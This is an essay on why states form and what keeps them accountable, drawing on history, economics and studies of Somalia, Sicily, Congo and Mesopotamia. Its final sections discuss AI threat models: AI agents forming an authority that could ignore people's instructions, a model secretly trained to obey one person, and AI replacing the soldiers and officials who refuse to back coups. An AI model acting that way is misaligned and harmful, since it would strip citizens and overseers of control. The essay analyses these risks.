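A weak Icelander with a good case might need to hand it over to someone powerful. In *The Rule of Law and the Limits of Anarchy*, Pavel accepts that societies without a monopoly of force can develop sophisticated law, but argues more generally that legal systems based on consent can't guarantee equality before the law.

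### Somalia after 1991

Somalia's central government collapsed in January 1991. In a 2007 study, Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare from the last years of the dictatorship with the same measures for 2000 to 2005 and found that 14 had improved. Infant mortality fell by about a quarter, but school enrolment and adult literacy declined. The comparison shows that losing a terrible government need not leave people worse off a decade later. It is weaker evidence about anarchy in general, because medicine and foreign aid also improved health in other poor countries. It also leaves out the early 1990s, when war and famine killed hundreds of thousands of people.

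The courts in Mogadishu developed much as Cowen predicted. During the 1990s, clans and business owners set up separate Islamic courts, each with its own militia, to deal with robbery and settle disputes. The courts formed an alliance, defeated the city's warlords in June 2006 and soon governed much of southern Somalia. Ethiopian troops drove them out that December. Since then, an internationally recognised government has shared control of the country with regional administrations and al-Shabaab, an armed group that grew out of the courts' militias and collects taxes even from businesses in the capital. Somaliland, in the north-west, began building its own government in 1991.

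Most Somalis have therefore lived under some organisation that taxes them and claims the final say over the use of force, although none has gained control of the whole country.

### The Sicilian mafia

The sociologist Diego Gambetta described the Sicilian mafia in 1993 as an industry that sells protection. A cattle breeder told Gambetta that he and the butcher each expected the other to cheat, so they both paid a third man to guarantee the sale. The economist Oriana Bandiera used this idea in 2003 to explain where the mafia began. After Sicily abolished feudalism in 1812, large estates broke up and many more owners needed guards. Guarding one farm drives thieves to its neighbours, who then need guards too, so the mafia could profit most where many owners competed for protection. In data from an 1880s parliamentary inquiry covering about 70 towns, Bandiera found that the mafia was more likely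 to be active where land was more divided.

Mafia families, which acted as protection firms, mostly kept to separate territories, as in Nozick's second outcome. In the late 1950s they set up a commission to settle disputes among themselves. In the early 1980s the faction from the town of Corleone killed hundreds of rivals, took control of the commission and used it to exercise its own power.

Market anarchists can object that the Italian state banned honest competitors and left the protection trade to criminals. The mafia also never replaced the state, and a court in Palermo convicted more than 300 of its members in 1987. Sicily is therefore better evidence that protection firms divide territory and combine than that they become states. Together, Sicily, Iceland and Mogadishu support the third premise if it is read as describing a tendency. The process can take decades or centuries, and a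 stronger state nearby may interrupt or complete it.

### An authority among AI agents

AI agents that deal with each other on behalf of different owners may also need protection against cheating. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2023 that AI agents might form an authority among themselves to restrain those that misbehave. He called it a Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.

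If AI agents could detect cheating within seconds, the discount factor between rounds would be almost 1, and the threat of exclusion could hold together a very large group. Cowen's problem would return in a worse form, because agents that could exclude a dangerous system could also exclude a useful competitor or ignore people's instructions. For now this is speculation. AI agents run on computers that companies own and states can seize, so any such authority would at first operate under an existing monopoly of force.

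## Why states have formed again and again

Iceland, Sicily and Somalia each had a state nearby or a recent memory of one, so they can't show whether people would build a state with no example to follow. The evidence for that comes from much earlier states that formed independently. The usual list includes those in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes. Today states claim almost all the land on Earth. Both facts suggest that the state is a convergent institution, but they support different versions of that claim.

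### Invention, survival and copying

Convergence can mean that separate peoples invented the state independently. To show this, archaeologists need early states in places that had no contact with each other. The Americas are the best case, because people there had been cut off from Eurasia for more than 10,000 years when states formed in southern Mexico, in the last few centuries BCE, and in Peru some centuries later. Egypt is a weaker case, because Mesopotamian goods and artistic motifs reached it before its first kings united the country around 3100 BCE. Farming villages arose independently in about a dozen regions, according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, so states were invented less often than farming.

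Societies can also have converged on the state because people tried many forms of organisation and states defeated the others, even if people did not invent the state repeatedly. The evidence for this would be that rival forms lost to states and that states grew most where war was fiercest.

A third possibility is that people copied the state or had it forced on them. Signs of this would include borrowed details, states that appeared soon after contact with older ones, and states that survived despite being too weak to win a war. Japan's leaders studied European governments after 1868 and took much of their constitution from Prussia. European empires drew most of Africa's borders. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, but they shouldn't be counted as if each had developed the state independently.

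The independent invention of states directly supports the claim that someone will acquire a monopoly of force wherever nobody holds one. If states spread only by defeating their rivals, stateless people are in danger mainly when they have a state for a neighbour. If people copied existing states, that shows very little about what they would do with none to copy.

### Farmers with nowhere to go

Village farmers governed themselves for thousands of years before the first states, and it isn't obvious why they would stop. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that they lost wars and could not get away. In the Amazon forest, a defeated village could clear new land somewhere else. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow valleys between desert, mountains and sea, so a defeated village had to stay and pay tribute. The winners needed officials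 to collect the tribute, which they could use to fight other villages. Eventually one ruler controlled the whole valley. Carneiro called the barrier to flight circumscription, and thought that crowding by neighbours could also prevent escape.

Carneiro saw the state as a "predictable response" to particular conditions, according to an abstract reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Circumscription Theory of the Origin of the State*. His theory holds that societies invent the state independently under those conditions, and it also predicts that states will not form where people can easily leave.

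Researchers disagree about Carneiro's circumscription theory. Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev, in *Circumscription Theory*, found that circumscription is unnecessary to explain simple chiefdoms, which often came before states. *Early State Formation* rejects the theory completely and argues that early states arose only in places with unusually abundant wild food. On that view, people stayed because the place was good, not because its surroundings were bad. But both explanations depend on the gap between the land a farmer has and the land she could move to, much as a worker's dependence on an employer depends on what he would lose by leaving. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, cite three studies that found states where running away was harder, so the general idea has held up better than Carneiro's account of deserts and mountains.

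### War and taxation

The sociologist Charles Tilly used Europe since the Middle Ages to describe what happened after the first conquests. A king who wanted to defeat his rivals needed money for soldiers. To raise it, he needed officials who knew what people owned, and courts and patrols to keep his taxpayers from robbing each other. The extra revenue then paid for the next war. Tilly thought these rulers built states without planning to, as a by-product of trying to win. "War makes states," he wrote in a 1985 essay that *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) quotes.

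The kind of state that formed depended partly on what a ruler could tax. England had valuable overseas trade, which a few customs officers could tax at the ports. French kings relied more on trade inside the country, so they needed tolls, poll taxes and a larger organisation to collect them.

Tilly counted some 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, which is strong evidence that competition removed most of them. The survivors all had armies and tax collectors, but so did many of the roughly 475 units that disappeared. A historian who studied only the survivors would miss this, and might conclude that armies and tax collectors make a state succeed. Tilly saw this problem, and wrote that "only the positive cases are well-documented". His numbers show that something like a state was likely to win in Europe, even though any particular attempt to build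 one would probably fail.

### Why a bandit settles down

Tilly compared rulers to racketeers, who sell protection against dangers they partly create. The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained why people might still prefer one racketeer to many. Roving bandits take everything they find, because whatever they leave behind will go to the next gang. People have little reason to plant or build. A bandit who can keep the others out has a reason to take less, since he will be back next year. He may even pay for roads and guards if they raise output enough to increase his tax revenue. Such a ruler is the stationary bandit Holcombe had in mind.

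McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, worked out how much such a ruler would take. In a simple version of their model, people produce 1 if nobody taxes them and 1 − t at a tax rate of t, because they work less when they keep less. An autocrat who lives only on taxes receives

R = t(1 − t) = t − t².

Revenue is highest where its slope, 1 − 2t, equals zero. The autocrat therefore sets t = 0.5, output falls to 0.5, and he collects 0.25. If he took 90%, he would collect only 0.09.

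Now suppose the rulers are a group whose members also work and trade, and earn a share F of all market income. They pay the same tax as everyone else and divide the revenue among themselves. After tax, producers keep a fraction 1 − t of an output of 1 − t, so the group's total income is

Y = t(1 − t) + F(1 − t)².

The slope of Y is 1 − 2t − 2F(1 − t). Setting it to zero and solving for t gives

t = (1 − 2F)/(2 − 2F).

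When F = 0.2, the group's tax rate is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. The group takes less than the autocrat because it bears a fifth of the loss when taxes discourage work.

| Rulers' share of market income, F | Tax rate | Output | Tax revenue | Left to producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 37.5% | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 16.7% | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

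At F = 0.5 the group does best by taking nothing for itself, although it would still collect taxes for public goods, which this version of the model leaves out. McGuire and Olson used the result to argue that a democratic majority redistributes less to itself than an autocrat does. However, the model assumes that everyone pays the same tax rate. As the essay *How to think about democracy and autocracy in 2023* objects, a majority could instead tax only the minority, and it would then bear little of the loss. Even the autocrat limits what he takes only as long as he needs what other people produce.

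A ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Suppose a family's oxen are worth 100 and bring him 20 a year in taxes on the harvest. If he expects to rule for ten years, leaving the oxen alone earns him 200. If he expects to rule for only three, it earns him 60, so he gains more by seizing them. Olson concluded that an insecure autocrat behaves much like a roving bandit.

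### Armed groups in eastern Congo

The Democratic Republic of the Congo provides a modern test of Olson's account, because its government lost control of large parts of the east in the 1990s. Sánchez de la Sierra's team interviewed villagers to reconstruct the yearly history of 239 villages and 411 mines from 1995. The team used two sudden rises in world prices. In 2000, demand for coltan, an ore used in Sony's new PlayStation 2, pushed its price from $90 to $590 a kilogram. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006. Coltan leaves the mine in heavy sacks that an armed group on the road can easily find and tax, whereas a miner can hide a day's gold in his clothes.

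If Olson is right, a higher coltan price should have made armed groups settle at the mines, and it did. Many groups also fought over the mines, and the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000. Each doubling of the coltan price raised an index of taxation, protection and local monopoly of force at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a place from the average). When the gold price rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings, and each doubling raised a similar index there by 0.33 standard deviations. These effects are modest, but villagers' faulty memories are unlikely to explain them, because the errors would have had to follow world prices and differ between mines and villages as the theory predicts.

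Some of the groups did much more than set up roadblocks. One militia, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017. It took censuses in the 108 villages it controlled, collected a monthly poll tax, punished theft and tax evasion, and had its own anthem.

Whether villagers gained depended on who ruled them, and a bandit's wish to keep collecting taxes was apparently not enough to make his rule good for them. An index of cattle purchases, weddings and new arrivals was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia than with no stationary bandit, and 0.32 higher under Congolese army soldiers who were running their own rackets. It was no higher under armed groups that served foreign interests. Villagers considered their rulers legitimate in 75% of cases when the rulers came from a village militia, but in only 17% when they came from outside.

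Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues tested Olson's point about time in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*. A military operation in eastern Congo stopped rebels from taxing certain villages but did not remove the rebels. An earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State*, describes how the groups that had administered and protected these villages then turned to violent theft. A government that takes away a bandit's future income without driving him out can therefore leave people worse off.

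These groups had all seen a state, so none of them invented it independently. The NDC-R's tax tokens, for example, resembled those of the Belgian colonial government. But the evidence from Congo shows that armed groups will tax and protect people when doing so is profitable, which makes independent invention more plausible.

### Grain

Early rulers needed something to tax too. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that states depended on whether a ruler could take farmers' food. Wheat ripens all at once, and farmers have to store it for the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest. The political scientist James Scott had already observed, in a passage the paper quotes, that "History records no cassava states." An older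 theory, which goes back to Adam Smith, holds instead that farming produced more food than farmers needed and that this surplus fed the first rulers.

Mayshar and colleagues ranked more than 1,200 societies, most of them from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, on a five-level scale from independent communities to large states. Simply comparing societies that grew cereals with those that did not could mislead, because a state might force its people to grow grain. The researchers therefore used climate to predict each society's main crop, estimating how many more calories the land could yield from cereals than from roots. Growing cereals raised a society by more than one level, for instance from independent villages to a small chiefdom. Once they accounted for cereal growing, the productivity of the land had no clear effect.

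Mayshar and colleagues found the same pattern after 1492, when crops crossed the Atlantic in both directions. Hierarchy increased where the new crops gave cereals a bigger advantage over roots, but not where they only made the land more productive. The researchers admit that none of their tests is conclusive, and that large grain stores might have required leaders for reasons other than taxation.

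*State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether grain and intensive farming came before or after states. It placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated how often each of the three had changed along its branches. Stateless cultures that grew grain became states at a rate of 0.07, and those that didn't at a rate of zero. Intensive farming, such as irrigation, was more often a result of states than a cause. It doubled the rate at which states appeared, from 0.03 to 0.06, but states took up intensive farming at six times the rate of other societies.

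The tree is a simplification, since people also learn from neighbours who speak unrelated languages. The zero is also hard to reconcile with 14 states in the sample, most of them in tropical Africa, whose people lived mainly on roots, fruit or vegetables. Grain made states much more likely, but it probably wasn't necessary.

### Canals in ancient Iraq

The evidence so far suggests that early states were efficient at seizing what others produced. Allen and colleagues provide the best evidence for a more favorable view, that people formed governments to do things they couldn't do separately. Around 2850 BCE, a river in southern Iraq burst its banks and changed course, leaving farms along its old course dry. The farmers could become herders, or they could dig long canals, which required several kin groups to cooperate. Rulers who only wanted to collect taxes would have preferred the places that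 still had water.

Allen and colleagues divided the region into 1,374 squares, each five kilometres wide. They compared squares that lost the river with squares whose water supply did not change, before and after the river moved. Losing the river raised the chance that a square belonged to a state by 14 percentage points, when the average was 6%. It raised the chance of having a canal by 12 points and the chance that the nearest city had a defensive wall by 11. It doubled the chance of tribute records in the nearest city.

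Because the river moved by accident, this is unusually good evidence that the need for canals helped cause new states to form. It is less clear that people cooperated freely. The archaeological periods in the study last about 240 years on average, long enough for a group to dig a canal together and for one family to control the water by the time of the group's grandchildren. Whoever controlled the canal would have had the same power as the owner of the only spring in Hayek's example. Scott argued that the walls of early states kept taxpayers in as well as enemies out, so the walls could be evidence of either cooperation or coercion.

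Some of these governments may not have been states by Weber's definition. A city's ruler, the *lugal*, had no enforceable authority over individuals and relied on the heads of kin groups to carry out decisions. The region's first cities also formed before the river moved. Uruk had several public buildings by about 3900 BCE, and Giosan (2025) suggests that tidal irrigation, not river canals, started the growth of cities near the coast. Allen and colleagues therefore better explain how states spread across the plain than how the first one formed.

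They also help explain why states were rare, even though people everywhere have problems that cooperation could solve. The effect appeared only where many people already lived and the land suited canals. Elsewhere, moving away or herding animals was apparently better than having a government.

### Cavalry and empires

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compared such explanations using data on 373 societies in 35 regions around the world over roughly 10,000 years. It tested 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations, to see which predicted a society's size, levels of hierarchy and specialised government a century later. Farming and warfare were the best predictors. Public works, trade and religion added little consistent predictive power.

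The strongest predictor was the spread of iron weapons and cavalry. In the equation for size, the arrival of both adds 0.32 points over the next century, which is about a doubling, since one point means a tenfold increase. Empires can hardly have caused the invention of cavalry, because stateless herders north of the Black Sea were the first to fight on horseback. Across Eurasia, very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

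Turchin and colleagues found no support for grain as a cause. This seems to contradict Mayshar and colleagues, but they mostly ask why some societies have states and others don't, while Turchin and colleagues follow societies as they grow, including many that already had states. Grain may help a state form, and war may determine how large it becomes. The first states in Mesopotamia and Egypt formed about two thousand years before iron weapons and cavalry appeared, so these cannot explain where states came from, but they do support the claim that states defeated or absorbed their rivals.

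The same study contains a warning against calling states inevitable. The most common gap between the adoption of farming and the first large state was about 2,000 years. In 23% of the regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, no large state had appeared by 1500.

### People who left

Scott thought historians had exaggerated the success of early states because states left the monuments and written records. In *Against the Grain* (2017) he described these states as small and fragile. Crowded towns bred epidemics, irrigation could poison the soil with salt, and subjects ran away from taxes and forced labour. The Third Dynasty of Ur, one of the best-organised states of ancient Mesopotamia, lasted about a century. When such a state fell, Scott argued, many of its people may have been better off. He estimated that herders, foragers and other people outside states still occupied a third of the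 globe some 400 years ago.

In an earlier book, *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott argued that many people in the highlands of Southeast Asia descended from people who had fled the rice-growing states of the valleys. They moved often and grew root crops that soldiers could not easily seize. Some specialists doubt that flight explains as much of highland life as Scott believed. Still, the highlands show that people could live beside states for centuries without forming or submitting to one, provided the land was hard enough to reach.

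This is a powerful objection to the idea that states were inevitable in the past, but it is weak today. Scott himself thought his account of the highlands no longer applied after about 1950, because roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach almost everywhere. If Carneiro was right that states form where people can't leave, as in the valleys of Peru, the whole world is now closer to meeting that condition.

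### Cities without rulers

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argued in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that large populations did not need rulers. Around 4000 BCE, people in what is now Ukraine built settlements that covered up to about 300 hectares and may have housed thousands. Archaeologists have found rings of similar houses there, but no palaces or royal graves. At Teotihuacan in Mexico, people stopped building great pyramids around 300 CE and built solid apartment buildings that housed most of the city's population of perhaps 100,000. Graeber and Wengrow suggested that the city had rejected rule by kings.

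A lack of palaces is uncertain evidence that a city had no powerful rulers, since rulers don't always leave obvious ones. Some archaeologists think many people lived in the Ukrainian settlements for only part of the year, and others believe Teotihuacan still had powerful rulers after 300. But scholars who claim that a city had a state should have to provide evidence too. If they assume that every large city had one, the claim that societies converge on states becomes true by definition. The Ukrainian sites are reasonable evidence against the view that size alone makes a state necessary.

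Graeber and Wengrow also denied that the state is a single thing. They separated control of violence, control of information and competition between charismatic leaders, and argued that early societies often had one or two of these without the rest. This weakens the case for independent invention, because Egypt, Peru and Mesopotamia may have arrived at rather different institutions that scholars later gave one name. *The two types of society* partly answers this objection. It sorted more than 400 past societies by 51 features and found that they fell into a limited number of recurring forms. But it used the same databank as Turchin and colleagues, so any bias in which societies the databank includes would affect both studies.

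### The league that lost to kings

Even in Europe, the territorial state had serious competitors. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt compared it with the city-states of Italy and the Hanseatic League, an association of nearly 200 trading towns around the North and Baltic Seas. The League had no king, capital or standing army, but its members could blockade ports and raise fleets. In 1370 they forced Denmark to confirm their trading rights and hand over several fortresses for 15 years.

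Spruyt thought the League lost to kings because of more than their bigger armies. Kings could impose common coins, weights and courts across a territory, which made trade cheaper, while each Hanseatic town had a reason to leave the cost of common projects to the others. Kings could also make more credible promises to foreigners, because they could punish subjects who broke a treaty, whereas a member town might ignore a treaty the League had signed. Rulers therefore preferred to deal with other rulers who controlled a territory, and they increasingly treated the League as an outsider. Its last general assembly met in 1669.

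The League is a good example of governance across a large area without a monopoly of force. It lasted some three centuries, longer than many states. Its end supports the view that Europe converged on the territorial state, but this happened partly because states recognised one another, which is closer to copying than to victory in war. Because the League's towns had governments that taxed, judged and defended their citizens, it shows only that Europe could have arranged its authorities differently, not that it could have done without them.

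### How far convergence goes

The case that states arose independently is sound, but it rests on only about half a dozen regions. In most of them, many farmers lived close together, grew crops that a ruler could find and store, and had little to gain by leaving. The evidence that states then overcame most other forms of organisation is much broader, especially for the last 500 years. Most of the states that exist now arose through copying and conquest. This evidence supports treating the premise about force as a strong tendency in settled societies. Nobody has shown that it is a law of history, and for thousands of years many people lived in ways that did not fit it.

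None of these explanations depends on states being good. Iraqi farmers may have gained water from theirs, but the defeated villagers in Carneiro's account were taxed. A state can also make its own territory safer without being any less cruel to the people it fights. *Origins of warfare and violence* concludes that a person was probably more likely to die in war in a society without rulers than in a more complex one. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (Basava, 2025) compared 73 societies and found little or no sign that larger or more centralised ones were either more or less likely to kill enemies indiscriminately.

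States are not permanent either. Societies have become more politically complex more often than they have become less so, according to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, but many have repeatedly expanded and collapsed. Competition reduced the number of political units in Europe from 500 to 25, but never united the continent under a single state. The conditions that favoured states can also change. Rulers settled down and protected people because they needed farmers to tax and soldiers to fight, and a ruler who needed neither would have less reason to do so.

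## What makes a state serve its people, and what AI changes

People have often used a ruler's need for taxes and soldiers to win much more than protection. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, but a war with the Scots left him short of money, and in 1640 he had to recall Parliament. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all its men, millions of whom had just fought for the country. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was sending men to fight in Vietnam who were too young to vote.

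The weapons an army uses affect whom a ruler needs. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, Drago and Laine (2025) borrow an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors, who dominated the battlefield, could use it. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men. According to the essays, once armies depended on these men, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

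A ruler's need for people does not protect those who cannot refuse. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers but gave them no rights. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people and made labour scarce everywhere. In England wages rose and serfdom faded, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants to the land. One common explanation is that eastern peasants had weaker village organisations and fewer towns to flee to.

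Public services that look like concessions can be tools of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that states built schools partly because they needed educated workers. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work the paper cites, found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts in order to teach obedience.

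### Bargains among the powerful

No ruler holds power alone, so the first people a ruler has to satisfy are usually other powerful people. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argued that in most societies, people with armed followers keep the peace because each has a privilege that fighting would put at risk, such as a trade monopoly or control of a court.

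Suppose two warlords each earn 30 a year from a trade monopoly. If they fight, the winner takes both monopolies, but the war cuts their combined value from 60 to 50, and each side spends 10 on fighting. With even odds, each can expect 25 − 10 = 15 from war, so both prefer peace. Now suppose a reformer lets anyone trade, and each warlord's income falls to 10. Each now expects more from war than from peace, provided the winner can restore the monopolies. A well-meant reform can therefore start a war by removing the privileges that kept the peace.

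North and his co-authors thought such a society could open up if its elites lived under the same law, if organisations could outlive their founders, and if political leaders controlled the whole military. A right that protects every noble is easier to extend to commoners than a king's personal favour. They estimated that only about 15% of the world's people lived in societies that had made this change. Their theory explains well how elites came to respect each other's rights, but less well why they shared those rights with everyone else. Pressure from below helps explain that.

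### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put that pressure at the centre of *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They compared the power of the state with that of society, meaning people's ability to organise and make rulers listen. If the state is much stronger, it becomes despotic. If it is much weaker, people live in fear of each other, or under the customs of clans and local strongmen. Liberty lasts only in a corridor between these outcomes, where state and society are both strong.

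Keeping the state and society in balance takes constant effort. When a government learns to tax more people, for example, those people may form parties, unions and newspapers to watch how it spends the money. Their demands then push the government to become more capable. Acemoglu and Robinson called this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

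The theory is persuasive but hard to test, because a historian who already knows how a country turned out can easily decide that it was in the corridor. Acemoglu and Robinson never plotted a country's path, which would have required scoring centuries of its history. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) used language models to do this scoring. For each decade, a model listed the events and trends that had affected the state and society, then scored the power of the state and the power of society from 0 to 10, using its earlier scores as context. Four models did this for twelve countries, at a total cost of about $15.

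On average, the models placed Britain, France, the United States and India inside the corridor. They rated the state as dominating society in China and Iran, and as weak in Somalia, Lebanon and Congo. Chile left the corridor after its 1973 coup and moved back toward it after 1990. Zambia was the only country in an unexpected region. The models put it inside the corridor because of its peaceful changes of government since 1991. In Iran after 1979 and China after 1949, the new rulers soon overpowered the mass movements that had put them in office.

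These results are weak evidence for the theory. The scoring prompts named Acemoglu and Robinson's book, and one model's response mentioned that the book uses Britain in this period as an example of a country in the corridor. The scores could therefore simply repeat the book's verdict. Songhori also compared one model's scores with V-Dem, a database of expert ratings. The scores for society often matched the expert ratings, but decade-to-decade changes in state power mostly did not, partly because the V-Dem measure covered only control of territory. V-Dem's ratings are probably in the models' training data too, so even a close match would be little evidence that the scores are accurate.

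The four models' agreement on decade-to-decade changes was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually treat that level as tentative. The paper also contains slips that a historian would catch. For example, it places the strong state under Congo's dictator Mobutu before the collapse at independence in 1960, though he took full power in 1965. The maps are an inexpensive first draft for specialists to correct.

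### What oil does to governments

Oil-rich countries show what can happen when rulers don't need taxpayers. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives mainly on income from natural resources. Its government has less reason to bargain with citizens over taxes, and it can spend that income on handouts, police or both. Many researchers think this makes oil-rich countries less democratic, which is part of what they call the resource curse.

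In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. But a comparison like this can't easily show that oil was the cause, since Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy even without oil.

In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using records that for some countries began in 1800. Countries did not on average become less democratic as their resource income rose, and in some tests they became more democratic. Menaldo later argued that the causation often runs the other way, because weak governments turn to oil when they can't collect other taxes.

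Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014 and found that oil's effect on democracy depended on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. After governments there took over the industry, oil-rich autocracies became less likely to turn into democracies. This fits the theory well, because oil could free rulers from depending on taxpayers only once the rulers received the money.

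Existing institutions also matter. In a 2019 study that *The Intelligence Curse* cites, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with competent officials for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

Autocrats also differ in how well they serve their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut its child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Oil-rich autocrats may not need their people's taxes, but Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, argue that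 such rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

### When machines can replace workers

AI could remove more of a ruler's dependence than oil does, since even an oil state needs soldiers and officials. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes how the value of human labour changes with three production functions:

- Farming age: Y = A F(T, L)
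- Industrial age: Y = A F(K, L)
- After AI that can do any job: Y = A F(K, L + M)

Y is output, A is technology and F describes how the inputs combine. In the farming age, land (T) was scarce and people (L) multiplied until they earned barely enough to live on. In the industrial age, companies could add capital (K) much faster than the population grew, so labour became the scarce input and wages rose about twentyfold. In the last case, machines (M) do the same work as people, and companies can build more of them without limit.

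A simple example shows what this does to workers' bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages make up about 60% of American output, so let output be A × K^0.4 × (L + M)^0.6. The table's figures are for the case where one machine worker (M) does as much as one person (L).

| Machine workers per person | Human wages as a share of output | Output lost if every person stops work |
|---|---|---|
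| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 34% |
| 9 | 6% | 6% |
| 99 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Wages in this example depend on the ratio of capital to human and machine workers combined, K/(L + M), so they need not fall if companies add capital as fast as they add machine workers. People could earn as much as before and still lose nearly all the power they get from being able to strike.

Drago and Laine start from that loss of power. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring them income and can remove them from power. In their account, AI will work better and more cheaply than people and supply the income instead, while surveillance and autonomous weapons will make revolt hopeless. They expect that governments and companies will then have no reason to pay for schools, wages or welfare, and that most will stop. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, and expect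 it to be stronger than the resource curse because AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out.

One possible warning sign is the share of a government's revenue that comes from AI companies. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A government that came to depend on AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil would be in danger, and there might be little time to respond. In a separate essay also titled *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago expects that societies will be unable to change course one to five years after such AI becomes widely available.

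The oil evidence supports part of this argument. It suggests that a government that doesn't depend on its citizens for income can more easily ignore them, but Norway shows that such a government may still serve them. Drago and Laine accept this example but reply that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's. The curse they describe is therefore a danger mainly for states that are already unaccountable, or whose institutions fail during the change.

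### Losing influence without a villain

Kulveit and colleagues reach a darker conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to neglect people. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it.
2. This happens partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought.
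3. AI that replaces this work weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where an organisation already gains by harming people, AI helps it do so more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads, as when a rich industry pays for political campaigns and gets the laws it wants.
6. If economies, cultures and states all drift away from what people want, people may permanently lose control of them, and even the means to stay alive.

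Competition pushes companies and states to replace people with AI. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps human officers may fear a rival that replaces them. Each decision to replace people can be sensible on its own. Kulveit and colleagues describe an early stage of rising wealth, low crime and efficient public services, in which citizens still vote but have less and less effect on what happens.

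The history of taxes, armies and oil supports the claim that influence depends on human work. The step to a permanent loss of control is much less certain, because voters could notice the change and stop it while they still had influence. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats a related outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very bad. It seems fair to treat a permanent loss of control the same way.

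### Coups without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster way to lose control in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs other people to drive the tanks, hold the television station and run the ministries afterwards, and any of them may refuse.

Such refusals have stopped coups. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law. The head of the army's special forces later testified that the president had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of their chamber, and that he had not carried out the order. The lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

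Davidson and his co-authors argue that sufficiently capable AI could replace the officers and officials who might refuse to help someone seize power. A president might fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a model to obey him, and the government might then install it without knowing about this training. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons. Established democracies would not be safe, because a coup would no longer require the cooperation of the officers and officials who protect them.

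The argument holds only if AI systems can fight, police and administer a country with little human help, and if the plotters can control them. It does not require a long economic decline, because a government could still depend on its citizens for most of its taxes on the day it lost control of its automated army.

Soldiers have never been very reliable at refusing illegal orders. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Soldiers often join whichever side they expect to win. An AI system that always refused illegal orders would guard against coups better than such soldiers do, but one that always obeyed its commander would be far worse. Automating an army could therefore make a coup harder or easier, depending on whose orders the machines accept and who can check this.

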